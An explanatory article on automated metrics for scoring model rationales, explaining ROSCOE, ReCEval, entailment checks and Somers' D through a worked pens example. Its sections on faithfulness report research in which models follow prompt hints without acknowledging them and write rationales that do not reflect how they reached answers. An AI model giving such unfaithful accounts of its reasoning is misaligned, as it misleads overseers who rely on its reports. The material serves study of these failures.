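# Automated metrics for checking whether a model's rationale supports its answer

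## What it means for a rationale to support an answer

Language models often write out reasoning, called a rationale, along with their answers. It may come before the answer, as a chain of thought, or after it, as an explanation. Automated metrics score rationales without a human reader. Some estimate how good the reasoning is as an argument, and others estimate whether the model reached its answer by that reasoning.

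Most metrics work on the same few objects. The source is the problem statement and any other context the model received. A step is one unit of the rationale, usually a sentence. A trace is the record of one model run on one question, including the rationale and answer.

Checking the answer cannot replace checking the rationale, because faulty reasoning often leads to a correct answer. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of the field, cites a benchmark in which up to 51.8% of the correctly answered olympiad-level mathematics problems had invalid reasoning. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over a supplied context, reports that 49.5% of the traces with at least one faulty step still reached the correct answer. In some of these traces, the model skipped the context and used a remembered fact that happened to fit, while in others it made a mistake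 and then corrected it.

### Three questions and one example

Suppose the source reads: "Mia has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 5. How many pens does she have left?" A model answers 7 and gives the rationale "3 boxes of 4 make 12; 12 minus 5 is 7". We can check this rationale for three separate properties. The first is correctness, whether each step is right. The second is support, whether the steps, taken as an argument, give good grounds for the answer 7. The third is faithfulness, the degree to which the rationale reflects what actually led the model to its answer.

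People use "good reasoning" for all of these, but they can come apart. In the variants below the model's answer is always 7.

| Version | Rationale | Steps correct? | Steps support 7? | Model used the steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "3 boxes of 4 make 12; 12 minus 5 is 7" | yes | yes | yes, by assumption |
| A | "3 boxes of 4 make 12; 12 minus 5 is 8" | no | no | open |
| B | "Pens are often blue" | yes | no | open |
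| C | the original, word for word, but the prompt contains a hint that the answer is 7 and the model copies it | yes | yes | no, by assumption |

Variant A has a false step, and its steps lead to 8, so they don't support the answer 7. If the model had answered 8, the steps would at least lead to its answer, despite the bad arithmetic. That rationale could still be faithful, since a model that miscalculates and writes down the miscalculation has accurately reported how it got its answer. A wrong step doesn't always ruin support, because a later step may correct it, as in the self-corrections that *GRACE* describes.

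Any metric that only checked whether each step was true would give Variant B full marks. Models do sometimes produce correct answers with rationales that have little bearing on the problem. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes models trained on grade-school maths problems paired with traces from unrelated problems. These models correctly answered 82% of problems like those in training but never produced a valid trace. The paper also cautions that a model may have done useful reasoning internally even when its trace is invalid, so the last column stays open for A and B.

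Some researchers use one term for both correctness and support. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) calls a trace valid when its steps are correct by the rules of the domain and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. It treats faithfulness as a separate property.

### Same text, different process

Variant C is the hard case because a metric that uses only the problem, the rationale and the answer must give it the same score as the original. All three are identical in both cases. Distinguishing them requires other information, such as the full prompt, the model's internal workings, or its behaviour when the prompt changes.

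Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem for citations in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A model given a document stating that Berlin is the capital of Germany may take the answer from the document, or it may already have the answer from training and cite the document because it matches, and the output is identical in both cases. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were of the second kind.

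*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) constructs a close variant of C. The same model either solves a maths problem step by step or receives the correct answer with an instruction to justify it. The dataset keeps a step-by-step solution only if its answer is correct, so both kinds of trace end with the same answer. Their wording can differ, however, which gives a metric more information than C does.

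In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), reasoning is faithful only if the prompt influences the answer through the rationale. In variant C, the hint in the prompt influences the answer directly, bypassing the rationale.

Researchers often use hints in experiments because they know the hints are there. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave misleading hints to 12 reasoning models and examined 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint. In 55.4% of these cases, the model's "thinking" text contained words related to the hint but the visible answer text did not. In 11.8%, neither text acknowledged the hint. Whether a rationale acknowledges the hint therefore depends partly on which text one counts as the rationale.

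Omitting a hint does not prove that a rationale is unfaithful, though. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a rationale is a compressed account, so one that omits a hint may only be incomplete. A hint can also affect the answer through the reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) lists, among other possibilities, a subtle bias that builds up, mostly silently, as the model writes. In that case the steps would have helped produce the answer. Variant C avoids this dispute only by assuming that the model copied the 7 and that the arithmetic contributed nothing, which we cannot assume about real traces.

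### Plausibility and grounding

Two other properties are easy to confuse with faithfulness. The first is plausibility, which is how convincing a rationale looks to a human reader. The original and variant C are equally plausible because their wording is identical.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because anyone who already understood how the model worked would not need an explanation. It also rejects usefulness as evidence of faithfulness, using the example of an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the nicer-looking explanations accompany correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

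Jacovi and Goldberg also propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so the two will always diverge on some input. They consider it more useful to establish whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular model, task or kind of input. Nobody has settled how to do that. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness measures as an open problem, because each measure is a proxy with its own assumptions and the conclusions vary across tasks and models.

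Grounding is the degree to which a rationale's content comes from the source. "Mia has 4 boxes" would be ungrounded, because the source gives 3. "Pens are often blue" is also ungrounded, even though it is true. Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish grounding from inference using the false step "Albert Einstein died in 1965". The step is ungrounded if the source gives 1955, and a bad inference if earlier steps state that he was born in 1879 and died at 76.

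Many researchers call grounding "faithfulness", which can confuse readers of this literature. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a suite of scores for reasoning steps, uses the word this way, and *GRACE* uses it in much the same way. Lee and Hockenmaier record both uses. They place the sense concerned with the model's internal process under coherence, because they reason that a final answer is unfaithful if the previous steps do not support it. Variant C is a counterexample, because its steps support the answer but the rationale is still unfaithful.

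### What the metrics are built from

Three tools recur in these metrics. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A natural-language-inference (NLI) model takes a premise and a claim and estimates whether the premise entails the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). A feature attribution gives each word of the input a number for how much it contributed to a model's output.

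Embeddings and NLI models compare pieces of text, so they are relevant to grounding, correctness and support. A feature attribution comes from the model that produced the answer. In variant C, it might give most of the weight to the hint, whereas in the original it would give most of the weight to the 3, the 4 and the 5.

### Intervention tests

Another way to test faithfulness is to change the rationale or the input and see what happens to the answer. Nwadike and colleagues reason that if a model depends on a step, changing that step should change the answer in a predictable way. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces four tests that alter the rationale, and *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduces one that alters the input.

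- Early answering: the researcher cuts the rationale off after each step and asks for the answer. If the model already gives 7 with no rationale at all, the steps may be post-hoc, meaning that the model wrote them when the answer was already certain.
- Adding mistakes: a second model puts an error into one step, for example "3 boxes of 4 make 14". The first model continues from there and answers. If it still answers 7, it is probably ignoring its own rationale.
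- Paraphrasing: a model without access to the question rewords the beginning of the rationale, and the first model continues. A fall in accuracy would suggest that the exact wording carried information hidden from a human reader.
- Filler tokens: a string of dots replaces the rationale. If the dots improve accuracy, the benefit may come from the extra computation and not from what the steps state.
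- Counterfactual edits: an editing program inserts words into the input until the answer changes, and the researcher looks for those words in the new explanation. In one of Atanasova and colleagues' cases, changing "a suit" to "a blue suit" turned the model's label from neutral to contradiction. The new explanation was "A man is not a tall person", with no mention of blue.

None of these tests is conclusive. The pens problem is easy enough that many models would answer 7 without any rationale, and early answering would then flag the steps as post-hoc even if they accurately described the model's calculation. Lanham and colleagues accept that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful, and that they had no independent way to check their results against the model's real process. They offer each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure. With counterfactual edits, the inserted word may change the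 answer indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to other words.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that existing faithfulness tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they all compare a model's outputs with its other outputs. A faithful model would have to pass these tests, but a model could also pass while producing its answers and explanations through different internal processes.

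### How researchers test a metric

Metrics also need testing, which is called meta-evaluation. One method starts with human-written rationales that researchers assume are sound. The researchers deliberately damage some of them, by deleting a step or changing a number, and check whether the damaged ones score lower. Variant A is a rationale damaged in this way. In the other method, people mark the errors in model-written rationales, and researchers compare those marks with the metric's scores. Golovneva and colleagues used both methods, damaging half of the material for the first and using labels from five expert annotators for the second.

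Deliberately damaging rationales gives nearly certain labels, but the errors may not resemble those that models make. Human labels cover real errors. Neither kind of label shows whether a rationale is faithful, since annotators who read variant C would find nothing to mark. A faithfulness metric needs cases where researchers know, or have arranged, what led the model to its answer.

The result of a meta-evaluation is often a Somers' D, a rank correlation that runs from -1 to 1. For a yes/no label, it is calculated over all pairs of one sound and one faulty rationale. It equals the fraction of pairs in which the metric gives the sound rationale the higher score, minus the fraction in which it gives the faulty one the higher score.

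Say a metric gives four sound rationales the scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and two faulty ones 0.8 and 0.3. That makes 4 × 2 = 8 pairs. Only one sound rationale beats the 0.8, but all four beat the 0.3, so the metric ranks 5 pairs correctly and 3 wrongly:

D = (5 − 3) / 8 = 0.25

The chance of ranking a random pair correctly is 5/8, or 62.5%. In general, let p be the share of pairs in the right order, q the share in the wrong order and t the share of ties, so that p + q + t = 1 and D = p − q. If a tie counts as half a success, as with a coin toss, the chance of a correct ranking is

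p + t/2 = p + (1 − p − q)/2 = (1 + D)/2

*Parameters behind "nonparametric" statistics* (Newson, 2002) gives the equivalent relation D = 2A − 1, where A is the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups. A D of 0 means the score does no better than a coin toss (A = 50%), and a D of 1 means that every sound rationale outscores every faulty one (A = 100%). A D of 0.25 corresponds to an A of 62.5%, a quarter of the way from chance to perfect separation.

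Golovneva and colleagues preferred Somers' D to the better-known Kendall's tau because the labels contain ties. The six rationales above form 15 pairs, and in 7 of them both rationales have the same label, so there is no correct order. The simplest version of Kendall's tau divides by all 15 pairs, so even a perfect metric could reach only 8/15, about 0.53. Somers' D leaves out the 7 tied pairs.

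## How ROSCOE scores a chain of reasoning steps

Golovneva and colleagues at Meta AI built ROSCOE, a suite of 18 automatic scores for step-by-step rationales. Most earlier metrics gave a text one overall number. ROSCOE's scores target particular kinds of error, so a low score hints at what is wrong. The scores run from 0 to 1, and 1 is perfect even for scores named after errors, so a Hallucination score near 1 means little sign of hallucination.

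Eleven of the scores are reference-free, meaning they need only the source and the rationale. The other seven also need a reference, which is a trusted rationale for the same problem, usually written by a person.

### The nine error types

To find out what goes wrong in rationales, Golovneva and colleagues prompted the language model GPT-3 for reasoning on several kinds of task. They read the results, along with some published examples, and sorted the errors into nine types. The examples in this table apply their definitions to the pens problem, in which Mia has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 5.

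| Error type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | faulty or odd grammar | "12 minus 5 be 7" |
| Factuality | a detail conflicts with the source | "Mia has 4 boxes" |
| Hallucination | the source doesn't contain the information, and it is irrelevant or wrong | "Mia's brother has 2 pens" |
| Redundancy | the information may be true but the answer doesn't need it | "Mia has more than one box" |
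| Repetition | a step restates an earlier one | "3 boxes of 4 make 12. The boxes hold 12 pens" |
| Missing step | the rationale lacks something the answer needs | "3 boxes of 4 make 12, so the answer is 7" |
| Coherency | steps contradict each other or don't hang together | "Mia has 12 pens. Mia has 10 pens" |
| Commonsense | the model lacks a piece of general knowledge | "She gives away 5, so she has 12 plus 5" |
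| Arithmetic | a calculation is wrong | "12 minus 5 is 8" |

One mistake can belong to several error types. In Variant A, the last step, "12 minus 5 is 8", is an arithmetic error, and it also makes the chain incoherent because the answer given is 7.

The five expert annotators later applied these error types to model-written rationales from five datasets. Missing steps were the most common error in every dataset. Even in 200 grade-school maths rationales, the annotators found only 7 arithmetic errors, compared with 81 cases of missing steps.

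### Matching steps to source sentences

ROSCOE splits the source into sentences and the rationale into steps, counting the final answer as the last step. It then computes an embedding for each sentence and each step. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

For each step hᵢ, ROSCOE finds the source sentence sⱼ with the highest cosine and rescales that cosine to lie between 0 and 1:

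align(hᵢ → s) = [1 + maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, sⱼ)] / 2

The rescaling gives a step with a cosine of 0 a score of 0.5. Because the score uses only the maximum cosine, a step needs to resemble only one source sentence. This suits a step that draws on one line of a long passage, but a step that correctly combines two sentences gets no credit for matching the second.

The arrow gives the direction of the search. For align(sⱼ → h), ROSCOE starts from source sentence sⱼ and finds the closest step in the rationale, h.

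### Semantic alignment

Ten of the 18 scores combine these alignments in some way. The simplest is Faithfulness-Step, the mean alignment of the N steps with the source:

Faithfulness-Step = (1/N) Σᵢ align(hᵢ → s)

Despite its name, ROSCOE's Faithfulness-Step score measures how well a rationale is grounded in the problem. It is meant to detect when a model has misread the problem or written a vague or irrelevant rationale. Faithfulness-Token adds the alignment of every token (a word or part of a word) and averages over steps and tokens together. A rationale has many more tokens than steps, so the tokens make up most of the score.

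Informativeness-Step, or Info-Step, searches in both directions. For a source of T sentences:

Info-Step = ½ × [(1/T) Σⱼ align(sⱼ → h) + (1/N) Σᵢ align(hᵢ → s)]

The first term falls when the rationale omits part of the source, and the second falls when it departs from the source. Repetition-Token, the last reference-free score in this family, detects a pair of steps whose tokens closely match.

The remaining six need a reference, r. Hallucination uses it to avoid flagging legitimate general knowledge:

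Hallucination = 1 − maxᵢ { [1 − align(hᵢ → s)] × [1 − align(hᵢ → r)] }

The product is large only when a step is far from both the source and the reference. "A year has 12 months" may not appear in the source, but if the reference uses it, the second factor is close to 0. If none of the cosines are negative, each factor is at most 0.5 and the product at most 0.25, so even a badly hallucinated step can't lower the score below 0.75.

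Missing Step starts from the reference and finds the reference step that has the poorest match in the rationale:

Missing Step = minₖ align(rₖ → h)

Redundancy identifies the rationale step with the poorest match in the reference. Commonsense identifies reference steps that are far from both the source and the rationale, since these may be facts that the model needed but lacked. Reasoning Alignment is the mean alignment of the rationale with the reference, and Semantic Coverage-Step compares how closely the rationale and the reference follow the source.

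A reference takes work to write, and scoring against it can penalize sound reasoning that uses different steps. Someone could also solve the pens problem by giving away one full box and one loose pen, which leaves 2 boxes of 4, minus 1 pen, or 7 pens. This argument is sound, but it contains neither "3 boxes of 4 make 12" nor "12 minus 5 is 7", so it could score poorly on Missing Step against a reference with those two steps.

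Missing steps, the most common error, are hard to find without a reference because a rationale with a gap may consist entirely of well-grounded sentences. Golovneva and colleagues report that their reference-free scores did not consistently detect removed steps.

### Semantic similarity

Three scores do without the search for a best match. Informativeness-Chain, or Info-Chain, uses one embedding for the whole rationale and one for the whole source:

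Info-Chain = [1 + cos(h, s)] / 2

Semantic Coverage-Chain has the same formula with the reference in place of the source. Repetition-Step compares every step with each earlier one and uses the most similar pair:

Repetition-Step = [1 − max cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)] / 2, over all pairs with j < i

Two identical steps have a cosine of 1, which brings the Repetition-Step score to 0. Two steps that are only worded alike can also bring it close to 0. For example, a correct solution about a gardener's potted plants, in which each sentence gives another number of plants, scored 0.001, about as low as rationales that did repeat steps.

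### Logical inference

Both scores in this family use an NLI model's estimate of the probability that one text contradicts another, written here as p:

Self-Consistency = 1 − max p(hᵢ, hⱼ), over all pairs of steps with j < i

Source-Consistency = 1 − max p(hᵢ, sⱼ), over all pairs of a step and a source sentence

Self-Consistency is relevant to variant A, where "12 minus 5 is 8" conflicts with "The answer is 7". If the model had answered 8, the steps would agree with each other and this score would miss the arithmetic error. Neither formula includes the probability of entailment, so an irrelevant step doesn't lower either score as long as it contradicts nothing.

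The NLI model can also miss a contradiction. In one example, the source describes people standing in a line for beer and curry, and the claim is "People standing in line". The rationale rejects the claim because the people are "not just standing in line", yet it scored 0.976 on Source-Consistency.

### Language coherence

The last three scores measure fluency. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so predictable prose has low perplexity. ROSCOE computes it with GPT-2 Large and inverts it so that higher is better. For Perplexity-Chain, GPT-2 predicts each token from everything earlier in the rationale. For Perplexity-Step, it uses only the earlier tokens of the same step. Grammar is the probability a separate classifier gives that a step is acceptable English, averaged over all steps.

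None of these scores uses the source, and fluency has little to do with whether an argument is sound. "One raise to any power be one, so our answer be 1" got a Grammar score of 0.053, though the mathematics is right. The classifier isn't fully reliable on grammar either. It gave 0.982 to a solution with a missing verb.

### Means and worst steps

Eight of the 18 scores depend on the worst step or pair of steps: Hallucination, Redundancy, Missing Step, Commonsense, the two repetition scores and the two consistency scores. Golovneva and colleagues explain this choice in their description of Source-Consistency, where they treat a contradiction anywhere in the rationale as a failure of the whole argument.

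Faithfulness-Step can hide such a failure because it is a mean. Suppose nine steps have an alignment of 0.9 and one has 0.5. The mean is 0.86, which looks good, even though the minimum is 0.5. One bad step affects the mean less as the rationale gets longer.

The worst-step scores have the opposite one, because a longer rationale gives the NLI model more chances to make a mistake. Ten steps and ten source sentences make 100 pairs for Source-Consistency. If the model wrongly flagged just 1% of harmless pairs, and did so independently, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

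1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Errors are probably not independent in practice, so the true figure would differ, but one mistaken judgement is enough to give a sound rationale a bad score.

### How the embedding model was trained

The alignment and similarity scores can only be as good as the embeddings. ROSCOE's come from a modified version of a sentence-embedding model that Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, trained by contrast. In the supervised form of their method, each training example has three parts: an anchor sentence a, a positive p that the anchor entails, and a negative n that contradicts it. The loss for one example is

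loss = −log { exp[cos(a, p)/τ] / Σⱼ ( exp[cos(a, pⱼ)/τ] + exp[cos(a, nⱼ)/τ] ) }

where the sum runs over all the positives and negatives in the current batch. The loss is small when the anchor is much closer to its own positive than to anything else. The temperature τ controls how much small differences matter.

Most texts in a batch are unrelated to the anchor, so they are easy to push away. The contradiction is a "hard negative" because it shares the anchor's topic and often its words. Gao and colleagues found that adding hard negatives raised the correlation with a standard set of similarity ratings from 84.9 to 86.2, where 100 is perfect.

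Golovneva and colleagues trained this model for five more epochs (passes over the training data), using reasoning instead of single sentences. They used the source as the anchor, a reference rationale as the positive, and a damaged copy of that rationale as the hard negative. In the pens example, the original rationale would be the positive and variant A could be the negative.

ROSCOE damages rationales in twelve ways. Eight apply to any subject: repeating a step, removing one, shuffling all the steps, swapping two, negating one, inserting a step from another problem, breaking the grammar, and replacing a named entity. The other four apply only to mathematics: replacing a number at random, replacing an operation at random, shuffling all the numbers, and shuffling all the operations. The training data came from seven datasets of logic, mathematics and commonsense questions.

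ROSCOE trains its embedding model with a temperature (τ) of 0.05. With one positive and one negative, the loss simplifies to log(1 + exp[−gap/τ]), where the gap is the source's cosine similarity to the positive minus its cosine similarity to the negative, the damaged copy. A gap of 0.01 gives a loss of 0.60 and a gap of 0.1 gives 0.13, so training pushes the damaged copy noticeably further from the source.

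During training the model embedded each rationale as a whole, but most of the alignment scores use it on single steps. Golovneva and colleagues suspect that the training improved the embeddings of whole rationales and may have worsened those of individual words and sentences.

The ROSCOE paper also reports results with two off-the-shelf embedding models, the original SimCSE and the general-purpose all-mpnet-base-v2. The choice of embeddings made a large difference for the kind of damage in variant A. When one number in a competition maths solution was changed, Info-Chain had a Somers' D of 0.70 with the fine-tuned embeddings, 0.08 with SimCSE and 0.19 with the general-purpose model. This means it ranked pairs correctly about 85%, 54% and 60% of the time, respectively. Faithfulness-Step, which works on single steps, improved less, from 0.07 with SimCSE to 0.38 with the fine-tuned embeddings.

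These tests used the same twelve kinds of damage as the training, but on different problems. The fine-tuned model may have learned to recognise the damage without learning to check arithmetic. For instance, a randomly substituted number often appears nowhere else in the solution, and the model could detect the substitution from that alone. On errors that models made themselves, the fine-tuned embeddings were usually no better than the off-the-shelf ones.

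The fine-tuned model is available on Hugging Face as *roscoe-512-roberta-base*. The scoring code is in the ParlAI repository, which its owner archived in November 2023, so anyone can still copy the code, but nobody maintains it there.

### The pens example by hand

The source has two sentences, and the original rationale has three steps, counting the answer. All cosines below are invented to show the arithmetic.

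| Step | Cosine with "Mia has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 5" | Cosine with "How many pens does she have left?" | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3 boxes of 4 make 12" | 0.80 | 0.40 | (1 + 0.80)/2 = 0.90 |
| "12 minus 5 is 7" | 0.50 | 0.30 | (1 + 0.50)/2 = 0.75 |
| "The answer is 7" | 0.20 | 0.40 | (1 + 0.40)/2 = 0.70 |

Faithfulness-Step is the mean of the last column:

(0.90 + 0.75 + 0.70) / 3 = 0.783

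For Info-Step we also need the search from the source to the rationale. The first source sentence is closest to the first step, with a cosine of 0.80 and an alignment of 0.90. The question has a best cosine of 0.40 and an alignment of 0.70. Their mean is 0.80, so

Info-Step = (0.80 + 0.783) / 2 = 0.792

In variant A, the second step becomes "12 minus 5 is 8". Only one character has changed, so suppose the step's cosine similarity with the first source sentence falls from 0.50 to 0.49. The step's alignment then falls to 0.745.

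For variant B, suppose "Pens are often blue" has cosines of 0.35 and 0.45 with the two source sentences. The table also includes a rationale that copies the first source sentence and then states the answer. The copied sentence has a cosine of 1 with the original and an assumed cosine of 0.45 with the question.

| Rationale | Step alignments | Faithfulness-Step | Info-Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90, 0.75, 0.70 | 0.783 | 0.792 |
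| Variant A | 0.90, 0.745, 0.70 | 0.782 | 0.791 |
| Variant B | 0.725, 0.70 | 0.713 | 0.706 |
| Copied sentence | 1.00, 0.70 | 0.850 | 0.856 |

Variant C would have the same scores as the original. Variant B scores lower, as it should. But variant A scores almost the same as the original, and the copied sentence scores higher than both variant A and the original, even though it contains no reasoning.

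### Why a wrong number hardly matters

The formula partly explains why the wrong number changes the score so little. If the best cosine of one step changes by δ, the rescaling halves the change and the mean divides it by the number of steps, N, so Faithfulness-Step changes by δ/(2N). In variant A, the cosine changes by 0.01 and the rationale has three steps, so the score changes by 0.01/6, or about 0.002. Golovneva and colleagues fixed their program's random seed because the embedding-based scores otherwise varied by about 0.01 between runs. The wrong number would have to change the cosine by 0.06 to change the score of a three-step rationale by that much.

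Research suggests that off-the-shelf embedding models often produce nearly the same embedding when only a number changes. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, for example a 20% stake and a 5% stake. The question's embedding should be closer to that of the right answer. On average it was closer in 54% of cases, while guessing would give 50%. The group of models most like ROSCOE's, which included a version of SimCSE, averaged 51%.

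Other altered facts have a similar effect. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, took short passages and changed one fact in each, such as a magnesium surface to a beryllium one. The altered copies had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 with the originals. Rewrites that kept every fact but changed the wording averaged 0.83, and the model ranked the altered copy above the faithful rewrite 99.6% of the time. The rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which explains part of their lower similarity but not the altered copies' 0.99. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), short answers that differed only in the crucial fact had an average cosine similarity of 0.91.

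Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, studied software that uses cosine similarity between embeddings to check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same. The check missed all 56 changes of meaning in the test, and changed quantities were among the hardest to detect. One rewrite turned an order to withhold a drug into an order to administer it, yet had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original. The test sets were small. When reversed instructions and faithful paraphrases shared equally many words with the original, however, the two strongest models distinguished them fairly well (area under the ROC curve between 0.79 and 0.90). This suggests that embeddings capture some of the change in meaning, but that differences in wording usually affect the score more.

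Training with hard negatives helps, as it did for ROSCOE, but it may not be enough. Adeola trained a model to rank faithful rewrites above altered copies, but the model still got the order wrong in about 70% of cases.

Another remedy is to check the numbers separately. *Reasoning on the Manifold* (2026) does this when comparing a reasoning text with a reconstruction of it, because semantic similarity can miss a numerical change. The numbers in those two texts should be identical, but a rationale is supposed to contain numbers that the source lacks. Neither the 12 nor the 7 appears in Mia's problem, so a program that compared numbers with the source would flag the correct answer as well as the 8. Even an embedding that recorded every digit perfectly would not help unless it also reflected that 12 minus 5 is 7.

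### Grounded text without an argument

Copying scores as well in a real example as it did in the invented one. Golovneva and colleagues discuss a reasoning problem with a passage about a Russian military campaign and a question about which event came first. The model's rationale reproduced most of the passage and drew no inference from it. It still received an Info-Step score of 0.966, because Info-Step measures only how closely a rationale relates to the source.

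A sound argument has to go beyond its source. In one logic problem, the rationale reads "Gary is red. All red things are nice. Gary is nice." The first two sentences come from the source, and the third follows from them. The third sentence lowered the rationale's average Faithfulness-Step score to 0.740, the lowest of any undamaged rationale in its dataset, even though the reasoning is correct.

The score can rank a bad rationale above a good one. In one example, the model was asked whether a tie being wrapped was a Christmas present. It correctly answered that the tie was for Father's Day, and scored 0.635. In the same dataset, a rationale about cooking an omelette scored 0.776 even though it mentioned a nurse who appears nowhere in the story.

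Cosine similarity is also symmetric, since cos(a, b) always equals cos(b, a), whereas support has a direction. Adeola gives the example that "A person in an orange shirt reaching up" entails "A person is reaching up", but the reverse doesn't hold because the shirt might be another colour. The arrows in ROSCOE's formulas determine which sentences it compares, but each comparison is still symmetric.

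*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) argues that the usual notion of semantic similarity mainly reflects topic and leaves out negation. ROSCOE's fine-tuning addresses this by including negated steps among its hard negatives, and Info-Chain became very sensitive to them. In one science question, the source states that a different moon phase occurs about once a week. A damaged rationale that began by denying this had an Info-Chain score of 0.542, while most undamaged rationales in that dataset scored above 0.92.

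Another damaged rationale from the same dataset correctly repeated that hunting reduces animal populations and that an organism is extinct when its population falls to zero. It then concluded that an animal would *not* be extinct if hunting reduced its population to zero. Info-Chain gave this rationale a score of 0.983. Golovneva and colleagues explain that the negation was in the conclusion, whose wording did not overlap with the source.

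## Checking each step with entailment models

An NLI model assigns probabilities to entailment, contradiction and neutral, which add up to 1. Unlike cosine similarity, these probabilities can change when the premise and the claim are swapped. For the premise "Mia has 3 boxes of 4 pens" and the claim "Mia has some pens", a good model gives nearly all the probability to entailment. If the sentences are swapped, most of it should move to neutral, because someone with some pens may have no boxes.

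The usual design is a pretrained language model with a small classifier on top. The model reads the premise and the claim as one text, so it can relate each word of one to each word of the other, whereas ROSCOE's embeddings compress each sentence separately. The classifier computes a score z for each label and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(entailment) = exp(z_e) / [exp(z_e) + exp(z_n) + exp(z_c)]

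An entailment model learns from pairs of sentences with human labels. For the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus of 2015, crowd workers read the caption of a photo and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. This produced about 570,000 pairs. A later collection, MultiNLI, added about 433,000 pairs from other kinds of text, such as fiction and telephone conversations.

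The labels therefore record what people ordinarily infer, which is a looser standard than logical entailment. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Sarah, who puts on her running shoes and stretches by the sidewalk at sunset. A model might put the probability that this entails "Sarah is going for an evening run" at 0.85, though she may have just come back from one. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls this kind of labeling "entailment by democracy" and warns that a model can score well on such data by copying people's mistakes.

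### Four choices

Anyone who builds an entailment check has to settle four things:

- The claim: it can be a whole step or a single clause. "3 boxes of 4 make 12, so after giving away 5 she has 7" contains two claims, and one score for the whole sentence doesn't show which of them is wrong.
- The premises: these can be the source, all the earlier steps, each earlier statement on its own, or a selected few.
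- The standard: the check can demand entailment, or it can accept whatever the premises don't contradict.
- The combination: the score for the whole rationale can be the minimum, the product or the mean of the step scores.

The choice of standard makes a large difference because of the neutral label:

1 − p(contradiction) = p(entailment) + p(neutral)

A contradiction-only score, like ROSCOE's two consistency scores, therefore gives a neutral claim the same credit as a proven one.

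For the combination, suppose each of ten steps has a 0.95 probability of being sound. The minimum and the mean are both 0.95, while the product is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. The product is the probability that all ten are sound if their errors are independent. Without that assumption we can only give bounds:

max(0, 1 − Σᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) ≤ P(all steps sound) ≤ minᵢ pᵢ

Here the bounds are 0.5 and 0.95, so the minimum step score is the most optimistic estimate that the scores allow. The product penalizes long rationales. Fifty steps at 0.95 give 0.08, even if every step is sound and the model is only slightly unsure of each.

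### ReCEval's correctness scores

*ReCEval*, a suite of metrics by Prasad and colleagues (2023), uses both standards, each with different premises. (It also has a score for informativeness, which works on another principle.)

ReCEval first splits each step into units, which are roughly clauses, and sorts them into premises and a conclusion. In "3 boxes of 4 make 12 and she gives away 5, so she has 7 left", the conclusion is "she has 7 left" and the other two clauses are premises. The first score tests for entailment within the step:

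Intra-step(i) = p_entail(premise units of step i → conclusion of step i)

The second looks for contradictions with everything established so far:

Inter-step(i) = 1 − max p_contradict(r, conclusion of step i)

where r runs over the source sentences and the conclusions of all earlier steps. For each score, the rationale gets the minimum over its steps.

This division of labour is sensible because the strict entailment test is reasonable for a step that states its own premises. Most earlier statements are unrelated to the current step, so nearly every step would fail if all the statements before it had to entail it individually.

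With T source sentences and N steps, the inter-step score requires NT + N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, a number that grows quickly and reaches 145 when T and N are both ten. Comparing each step with only the few before it would take less computation, but it would miss a step that contradicts something much earlier.

Prasad and colleagues tested ReCEval on damaged rationales from EntailmentBank, a collection of science questions with human-written proofs that combine a few sentences at a time into a new conclusion. When the damage was an invented claim, ReCEval reached a Somers' D of 0.89, compared with 0.20 for ROSCOE's contradiction-only scores. That means ReCEval ranked about 94% of pairs correctly and ROSCOE 60%. An invented claim usually neither follows from its premises nor contradicts them, so only a test for entailment penalises it.

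ReCEval reached only 0.39, or about 70% of pairs, on swapped steps. Swapping two whole steps leaves the premises and conclusion within each step unchanged, so the intra-step score can't detect the swap. The inter-step score can detect little more, because statements that are consistent in one order are consistent in any order.

EntailmentBank also suits the method unusually well because its steps state their premises. By contrast, a step such as "12 minus 5 is 7" is a single clause, so splitting it leaves no separate premise that could entail the conclusion. The same argument can therefore get different intra-step scores depending on how the model punctuates it.

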